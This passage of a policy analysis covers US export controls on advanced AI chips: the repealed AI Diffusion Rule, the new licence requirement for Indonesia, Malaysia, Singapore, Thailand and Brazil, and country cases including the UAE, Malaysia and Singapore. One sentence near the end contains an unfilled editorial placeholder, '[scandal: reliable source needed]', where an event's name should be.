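A memorandum between two governments does not amend US export regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still has to license the shipments or change its rules, and it can attach conditions to each licence. White House support makes approval much more likely, but a company cannot rely on the memorandum to overturn a rejection.

Pax Silica is an even looser arrangement. The State Department launched it in December 2025 for countries that want to depend less on China for the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chip factories and data centres. Members sign a declaration pledging, among other things, to protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. It is not a treaty and provides no licence exemption. Singapore was an early signatory but is still on the list of countries that need licences.

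Under the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025, groups of American companies propose packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models and security measures for foreign markets. The Commerce Department chooses which packages to promote with diplomatic help and government-backed finance. A chosen package must still comply with export controls, including any licence requirement. But its foreign buyer has an advantage, because the department that will decide on the licence has already decided to promote the sale.

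### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule was the only attempt to write into law, with specific numbers, a general arrangement giving buyers access to chips in return for security. The Biden administration published it in January 2025, in its last week in office. The rule would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, but relaxed that requirement depending on where the buyer was located and headquartered. Commentators called the three resulting groups tiers.

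| Tier | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 close partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | No limit on companies based there |
| Middle | More than 120 countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland and the Gulf states | Limits on buyers and on each country |
| Bottom | China and other arms-embargoed countries, and Macau | Licences that BIS would usually refuse |

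The rule expressed the middle tier's limits in total processing performance. Dividing by the H100's score of 15,824 converts them into chips. For the limit on a whole country:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 H100s

| Limit in the middle tier | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer's small orders in a year, without a licence | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| All ordinary licences for one country, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
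| One "national" validated end user in one country, by the end of 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

Small orders did not count towards a country's limit. A government could roughly double that limit by signing an arrangement with the United States on export controls and technology security.

Companies had more to gain from security than governments did. One validated operator could install more than six times as many chips as all its country's ordinary buyers combined. To qualify, it had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest security baseline for commercial cloud services that hold its unclassified data. It also had to meet standards for buildings and staff vetting, report to BIS, and limit its dependence on suppliers in arms-embargoed countries.

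Companies from top-tier countries could apply for "universal" status and build in most of the world under a single authorisation. They had to keep at least 75 per cent of their AI computing in those countries and could put no more than 7 per cent in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States.

Supporters expected the rule to keep most of the world's advanced computing in the United States and allied countries, and to give everyone else a reason to invest in security. But it was weak against small orders, because ten shell companies that each bought 1,700 chips a year could have collected 17,000 without a licence.

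Countries outside the top tier objected immediately. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in it. The European Commission argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk, and Poland's government also protested. The division did not fit the EU's single market, in which goods normally move freely. A company that moved its servers from Berlin to Warsaw would have had to consider whether it needed American permission. Gayed, who sees the rule as central planning, argues that it pushed allied governments to negotiate with non-American suppliers. (The same newsletter promotes Nvidia's shares as an investment idea.)

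BIS abandoned the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. It said the rule would have reduced dozens of countries to "second-tier status". BIS formally repealed the rule 18 months later.

### Licences for five countries

The rule that repealed the tiers and caps also introduced the licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The requirement covers exports to each country and transfers within it, including those of related software and technology. Shipments already on their way had a conditional 30-day grace period, according to Morrison Foerster.

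BIS cites the risk of diversion, which it calls "higher-than-normal" in one part of the document and "unacceptable" in another. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the rule gives no country-by-country account of the evidence. Smuggling cases and press investigations help explain the choice of Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, but Brazil does not appear in the main US prosecutions. Servers in the *Liaw* case also allegedly passed through Taiwan, and one order went through a Japanese company, yet neither Taiwan nor Japan is on the list. Diplomatic ties or confidence in local enforcement may therefore have influenced the choice, along with the record of diversion.

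Buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. Gayed says the reports are monthly and the first were due on 1 December 2026.

Suppose four companies each want to install 1,000 H100s, and none of them will rent significant computing to Chinese-owned customers:

| Company's headquarters | Data centre in Kuala Lumpur | Data centre in Warsaw |
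|---|---|---|
| United States | No licence, but the exporter reports the sale | No licence |
| Germany | Licence | No licence |
| Malaysia | Licence | No licence |
| China | Licence | Licence |

The German company loses most from the change. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, it could have sought universal status and built in Malaysia because its headquarters are in an allied country. Under the new rule, it needs a licence there, just as a Malaysian company does, however well it guards the site. The Malaysian company is also worse off in one respect, because the old rule would have let it buy about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Both companies are better off in Warsaw, because Poland no longer has a cap.

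The security argument for favouring American owners is that US courts and regulators can reach them easily, and that the monthly reports should show BIS where their chips were going. But an American address is a weak safeguard on its own. In the Tampa case, the alleged front company that bought chips for customers in China was based in Florida. Gayed, who approves of the exemption, sees its importance as commercial, because it favours American cloud companies over foreign competitors in five fast-growing markets.

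### How the licensing works

BIS will review applications for the five countries case by case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026). The phrase doesn't mean much by itself, because in January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips going to China. That policy covered chips with a TPP below 21,000, including Nvidia's H200, and attached conditions such as independent testing and a volume limit. So a hospital in Singapore and an internet company in Shenzhen could both face "case-by-case" review for the same chip, even though Washington regards their countries very differently. The difference will show in how often BIS approves applications, how long it takes and what conditions it adds.

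The Secretary of Commerce can add a country to the list of five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes this as consultation rather than consent.

Countries that tolerate evasion of the rule risk import restrictions and tighter licensing. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the Commerce Department may also consider "downgrading the country's status in the U.S. export control regime". "Status" probably refers to a country's place in the lettered groups. If so, a downgrade could hurt industries unrelated to AI, because those groups also determine who can buy many other sensitive goods without a licence. The department could also put the foreign companies involved on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them.

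Whether a country is trusted depends largely on what counts as tolerating evasion. On 1 December a Malaysian minister said that the authorities were struggling to enforce the new rules because they lacked proper records of who was buying chips, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). A government in that position may be willing to stop smuggling but unable to detect it, and US officials could find this hard to distinguish from indifference.

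The listed countries have mostly responded by promising closer checks. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) quotes a Singaporean spokesperson as saying the government did not condone companies using their association with the country to break other countries' laws. Thailand's vice-minister for commerce said Thailand did not want to become a transshipment hub and would examine data centres more closely. Indonesia was reviewing the rule and asking companies about its likely effects.

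### Which conditions are law?

Officials and analysts usually have five criteria in mind for a trusted partner. Some are legal conditions for a particular privilege, while others only influence how officials use their discretion.

| Criterion | Legal condition | Political expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion record | Yes, in part: it is BIS's stated ground for the five-country requirement, and BIS considers a company's own record before validating it | How much diversion is too much, and what a country must do to leave the list |
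| Ownership | Yes: an American parent brings an exemption in the five countries, and a Chinese parent brings a licence requirement almost everywhere | Avoiding large Chinese minority shareholders |
| Data-centre security | Only for data-centre validated end users, if that status survives, or where BIS writes it into a licence | Good security in general |
| Matching export controls | Yes for quantum computers and some chip-making technology; no for AI chips | Closer alignment under agreements between governments |
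| Research security | No | Cooperation under some technology agreements |

Ownership is the clearest of the five and the hardest to change. A Malaysian cloud company can hire guards, vet its staff and install location software, but to have an American parent it would have to sell itself to an American company.

A government can improve its country's diversion record by inspecting warehouses or prosecuting smugglers, but it has no published standard to aim for. More enforcement can also make the record look worse at first, because a country that searches for smuggled chips will find more of them than one that does not.

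The repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule removed most of the legal benefit of securing a data centre. An operator that builds a well-protected site may still get its licence sooner, and BIS may require such protection as a condition. But the operator can no longer calculate the return on its investment, as it could under the rule, which would have raised its limit to 320,000 chips for meeting the security standard. Defenders of the present approach can reply that fixed limits were arbitrary and that officials can judge each site better on its merits. Judging sites individually requires enough staff to visit them, and BIS has been short of staff for years.

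CSIS has proposed restoring part of the incentive by offering American technology on streamlined terms to companies that volunteer for checks on who is using their chips. The government would reserve penalties for companies that persistently break the rules. No current rule provides for this. The Chip Security Act would not quite do so either, because it would require security mechanisms on exported chips generally, so accepting one would not distinguish a buyer from any other. But the original 2025 bill, as CSIS described it, would have let the Secretary of Commerce recommend changes to export rules based on how well buyers complied, which could eventually have given buyers with good records easier access.

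Research security is the factor least connected to chip access. Some technology agreements include it, such as one that the United States and South Korea signed in October 2025, which also covers AI exports. But none of the chip privileges described here depends on how a country's universities vet their visitors or disclose foreign money. Even if a university in Singapore adopted all of Canada's research-security policy, a data centre there would still need a licence for H100s.

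## How have countries gained or lost that trust?

US officials have wide discretion over chip exports, so the best test of whether safeguards earn a country access to chips is what happened to governments that adopted them. The effect of safeguards is hard to isolate, because most of these governments were also bargaining with Washington over investment, tariffs or defence.

### The United Arab Emirates

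In 2023 the United States began to require licences for advanced chips going to the United Arab Emirates. It was worried about G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that used Chinese hardware and held shares in Chinese technology firms. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. That December, G42's chief executive told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. By February 2024 G42's investment fund had reportedly sold its Chinese holdings.

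In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. The two companies signed a binding agreement on security and customer checks, which they had worked out with the US and UAE governments.

Microsoft says that the Biden administration's licences let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 A100 chips in the Emirates, and that the Trump administration approved the equivalent of another 60,400 in September 2025. G42 had to wait until November 2025, when the Commerce Department allowed it to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. In July 2026 BIS moved the Emirates into the favoured country group A:5, but excluded AI chips from the benefits.

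G42 probably had to drop its Chinese suppliers, since members of Congress were calling for action against it in early 2024. But that wasn't enough, since G42 didn't get its own licence until 19 months after the Microsoft agreement. In the meantime, the Emirates had promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that BIS had issued the first licences under the two governments' May 2025 agreement only after the Emirates made firm plans for matching investment.

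Critics also point to private business dealings. The New York Times reported in 2025 that, at about the time of the chip negotiations, an investment firm chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon had used $2 billion of a digital currency issued by the Trump family's crypto company. The newspaper found no evidence that either side had explicitly offered one deal in return for the other, and the White House denied any conflict of interest.

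### Malaysia

Malaysia tightened its rules under pressure. In July 2025, it announced its own chip export controls a week after reports that Washington might restrict chip exports to Malaysia and Thailand, according to Chee's *Malaysia Puts US AI Chips On Tighter Export Control* (2025). AFP's *Malaysia clamps down on export, transit of US-made AI chips* (2025) reported that the trade ministry said all exports, transshipments and transits of high-performance American AI chips now needed a permit.

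The legal text was much narrower than the announcement. *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*, an analysis by the law firm Baker McKenzie, explains that the directive is based on a power to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Exporters have to give the ministry 30 days' notice only if they know or have reason to suspect that the chips will support such weapons or go to someone involved with them. The ministry then decides whether to require a permit. The directive's technical description of the chips mirrors 3A090, but an exporter sending H100s to a Chinese internet company to run a chatbot might have nothing to report, unless the chips were already on Malaysia's main control list.

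The directive also did not cover chips that stayed in the country. Malaysia required no licence to import them and did not make data centres disclose their end users, according to Teoh's *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026). People in the industry estimated that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity served the Chinese market. Nvidia's terms were stricter than Malaysian law. The company required its cloud partners to provide some information about customers and to limit Chinese business to 49 per cent of their services.

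In October 2025 Malaysia promised far more in a trade deal with Washington. The *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), published by The American Presidency Project, committed Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" and to cooperate in restricting its nationals' dealings with companies on the Entity List. In return, if Washington decided that Malaysia was cooperating, it "may take such cooperation into account" in running its export controls, but it was not obliged to.

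The agreement never took effect. It met a domestic backlash and Malaysia did not ratify it, according to Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States*. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that had pushed Malaysia to negotiate. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, then called the agreement "null and void", according to The Star's *ART is ‘null and void’, Johari confirms after Supreme Court ruling* (2026). But neither side had sent a formal notice of termination by mid-March (RANE's *Kuala Lumpur declares trade deal null and void* (2026)).

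On 10 November 2026 Johari said that Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix, was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence or formal foreign request. Three days later his ministry stressed that it had not cleared the company. BIS announced the licence requirement on 16 November, and by 18 November Malaysia was investigating Megaspeed's local unit, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). On 24 November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, three of them listed under Malaysia. Malaysia told its data centres not to host or serve any of the seven, Mustaffa reported in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026).

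Malaysia's 2025 directive may have delayed US action by 16 months at most, though Washington may instead have held back for the sake of the trade talks. By late 2026, American officials were also worried about Chinese companies renting chips inside Malaysia, which a permit requirement for chips leaving the country could not prevent.

Malaysia has asked the US for a list of chip importers, complaining that Washington expects it to enforce the rules without knowing who is buying the chips (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026). The request is reasonable, since BIS will see many of the names in licence applications and exporters' reports. But in the 16 months after it announced the permit rule, Malaysia could also have required importers to register with its own customs service.

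### Singapore

Singapore did more to investigate suspect companies and ended up on the same list. Its police and customs began investigating several, including Megaspeed, in February 2025. That June, it let BIS officials inspect goods and documents at Megaspeed's premises, according to Tham's *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (2026). It also gave former Megaspeed executive Alice Huang a stern warning for knowingly giving the police inaccurate information, and barred her from returning to Singapore. In December 2025, it joined Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains.

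Singapore says the cooperation went mostly one way. Its home affairs ministry complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its investigations despite repeated requests, especially in the Super Micro case, as Ng reported in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* (2026). American prosecutors may have been protecting their own case, which was still growing, but a government can hardly prosecute a smuggler when another country withholds the evidence.

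Singapore's trade figures make it look worse than it is. Nvidia attributed 22 per cent of its global chip revenue to Singapore, but buyers use only about 1 per cent of the chips there, according to 2025 figures that Tham cites. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong explained that the vast majority of advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. Companies order the chips there, and suppliers ship them elsewhere. This is usually legal, but it means Singapore's customs officers never see most of the chips its companies pay for.

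On 17 November, the day after BIS named Singapore as a diversion risk, the head of the bureau met a Singaporean minister. According to Singapore, both acknowledged a strong record of cooperation. They agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access". So Singapore may get faster licences because of its record, but it was not given an exemption.

### Switzerland

Switzerland's treatment changed twice without any obvious change in its behaviour. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule put it in the middle tier, below Germany and Italy, although it had long been in group A:5. BIS did not explain each country's placement separately. Neutrality alone does not explain Switzerland's, because Ireland is also neutral and was in the top tier, while Poland and Portugal belong to NATO and were not.

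The limits could have affected Swiss research. Alps, the national supercomputer in Lugano, contains 10,752 of Nvidia's GH200 processors, each roughly comparable to an H100. Under the rule, ordinary licences for the whole country would have covered about 49,900 H100s over three years:

10,752 ÷ 49,900 ≈ 22 per cent

Alps would not have counted against the allowance because it was already running, but a replacement of the same size would have used more than a fifth of it.

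The Swiss government raised the matter with Washington, but BIS abandoned the rule in May 2025, before the caps took effect. Nvidia and other American companies had attacked the rule from the start, and their lobbying probably helped Switzerland more than its own diplomacy did.

Three months later President Trump imposed a 39 per cent tariff on Swiss goods. The two governments agreed to cut it to 15 per cent that November, after Swiss companies promised to invest at least $200 billion in the United States. Swiss buyers needed no licence for AI chips at any point in the dispute, so disagreements over trade do not automatically lead to chip restrictions.

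### Australia and Britain

Australia and Britain got the most explicit bargain, although it covered military technology and not AI chips. In December 2023 Congress offered to exempt them from most American arms-export licences as part of AUKUS, the three countries' defence pact, if the State Department certified that their export controls were comparable to America's.

Australia passed a new law in March 2024, while Britain relied mainly on existing laws, including the National Security Act. The State Department did not certify either country in April, its first opportunity, but certified both in August, and the exemption began on 1 September. It applies only to approved users, and the most sensitive technologies still need a licence. In April, BIS had separately removed most of its remaining licence requirements for the two countries.

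The safeguards clearly mattered here, because the law made them a condition. But Congress made the offer only to these two allies, so another country could not have qualified by passing the same law as Australia. The bargain also didn't improve access to AI chips, because neither country had needed a licence to import them.

Part of the burden of Australia's new law fell on academics. The country's earlier controls applied mainly to sending technology abroad. Now a professor in Melbourne may need a permit to explain controlled sensor technology to a Chinese doctoral student in the same laboratory, much as under the American deemed-export rule. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison. After universities and scientific bodies objected, the government added an exception for fundamental research. Americans, Britons and citizens of 25 listed countries are also exempt. The restrictions therefore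 fall mostly on applied research and on students from countries such as China.

### Does protecting universities help a country get chips?

No publicly known chip licence depends on how a country protects its universities. BIS keeps individual licences confidential, though, so one could contain such a condition.

In October 2025, South Korea signed a technology agreement with the United States that covers both research security and AI exports. Within days, Nvidia announced plans to supply more than 260,000 processors to the country. The research-security clause cannot have made this sale possible, because South Korea already needed no licence for the processors. The agreement is also a statement of intentions that does not bind either government.

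Malaysia's trade agreement went into far more detail on security. Its main text covers export controls, sanctions and investment screening, but not universities.

The European Union came closest to a written exchange of security measures for access to American chips. In a joint statement with the United States in August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, to stop technology leaking to "destinations of concern". The United States said it would "endeavor to facilitate such exports once such requirements are in place". The requirements concern technology in general, and the statement does not mention vetting researchers or disclosing foreign grants.

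The law behind Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, lets the European Commission restrict sensitive projects to organisations in EU member states, or in those states and selected other countries. A government that protects research well might therefore get its scientists into a European quantum project, but that would not affect a US decision on whether to allow exports of Nvidia's H100 AI chips to its country.

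The main exception is a university that buys the chips itself. In October 2023 the Financial Times reported that staff at KAUST, a Saudi university that was building a supercomputer with Nvidia processors, feared it could lose access to American chips because of its collaboration with Chinese institutions. An export official has good reason to check who will use such a machine, which depends partly on the university's visiting scholars and joint projects. But that check covers only one buyer, and good research security at KAUST would not give the official a reason to trust a commercial data centre in Riyadh.

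### Investment, alliances and commercial pressure

An alliance with the United States does not explain who needs a licence:

| Country | US ally by defence treaty | Licence needed for a local company to import H100s, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Australia and Britain | Yes | No |
| Thailand | Yes | Yes |
| Switzerland | No | No |
| Malaysia and Singapore | No | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | No | Yes |

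Fear of diversion fits the table better. Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore all appear in smuggling cases or press investigations, but Switzerland does not. The Bureau of Industry and Security also gives diversion as its reason, although outsiders cannot check its judgement of each country.

Investment may help a country get the licences it needs. Malaysia's agreement committed it to facilitate about $70 billion of investment in the United States over ten years, a twentieth of what the Emirates promised over the same period. The Emirates could also offer cheap energy and a site for one of the world's largest data-centre campuses, which American companies wanted to use. Because the Emirates offered both security measures and money, their case cannot show how much either would have helped alone.

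Commercial interests are clearest in the exemption for American-owned buyers. It protects a lot of business in Malaysia, where, according to Mustaffa, the United States was the largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, at about RM60 billion.

Domestic politics probably affected the timing. News of [scandal: reliable source needed] broke on 8 November, and BIS announced the rule eight days later. BIS had been studying Chinese companies' use of rented chips since the summer, so the scandal is unlikely to have produced the policy, but it made delay much harder to defend. Nothing Malaysia or Singapore did in those eight days could have made much difference.

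### Do strict terms push buyers towards China?

Opponents of tight controls warn that buyers will turn to Chinese chips if Washington keeps changing the rules. The rules have been unpredictable. Data centres often take two years or more to plan and build, so a company that started one in Kuala Lumpur in late 2024 could have seen Washington announce a national cap on chips, drop it, and impose a licence requirement at three days' notice before the first server arrived.

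CSIS supports the warning by comparison with the American F-35 fighter, which it says Spain, Portugal and Switzerland reconsidered buying partly because they worried about US control through its software. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because CSIS also lists rising costs among the reasons, and European companies make other fighters. CSIS expects chip companies in Europe and Israel to benefit from similar worries, but none of them yet offers a substitute for Nvidia's processors on a comparable scale.

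In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI chips by 2026. BIS had just warned that using these chips anywhere could break US export rules. The government withdrew the statement a day later, after a White House adviser had reacted publicly, and Huawei said it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia. The episode shows that some officials were interested in a Chinese alternative and that American pressure could quickly make them retreat.

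Chinese suppliers have had few chips to spare for foreign buyers. The head of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, and that most or all would go to customers in China. In late 2026 Chinese developers were still waiting for domestic chips. G42 accepted strict American terms and gave up its Chinese suppliers, presumably because they could not offer anything as good.

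So far, the more visible effect in Malaysia is that companies are postponing projects. Even before BIS announced the rule, bankers told Teoh that about half of financing deals for planned data centres had stalled and that they expected delays of up to six months. A property consultant told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not fled. A former manager of a Malaysian project thought that up to half of the capacity under contract in South-East Asia might never be built. These are opinions from people with money or careers in the industry. Nobody in either report described replacing Nvidia's chips with Huawei's.

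The argument is stronger over a longer period, because if Huawei eventually has chips to export, a buyer who has seen three changes of American policy in two years may accept slower hardware for a reliable supply. Malaysia has also refused to choose between American and Chinese companies. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said on 1 December that he would accept American conditions on American firms, which he described as requiring them to export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. He would not agree to stop Chinese firms from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Neither condition appears in BIS's summary of the November rule, so he may have been describing demands from the wider trade talks.

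Five days later Anwar said that Malaysia was still negotiating. The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026) reported that he had discussed the restrictions with Singapore's prime minister and hoped to raise them with Indonesia's president, because a common position among South-East Asian countries would strengthen their case. But Singapore's and Malaysia's interests only partly overlap. Singapore uses few of the chips sold through it and can offer inspections in return for easier licences, while Malaysia has built much of its industry around Chinese customers that the rule is meant to exclude.
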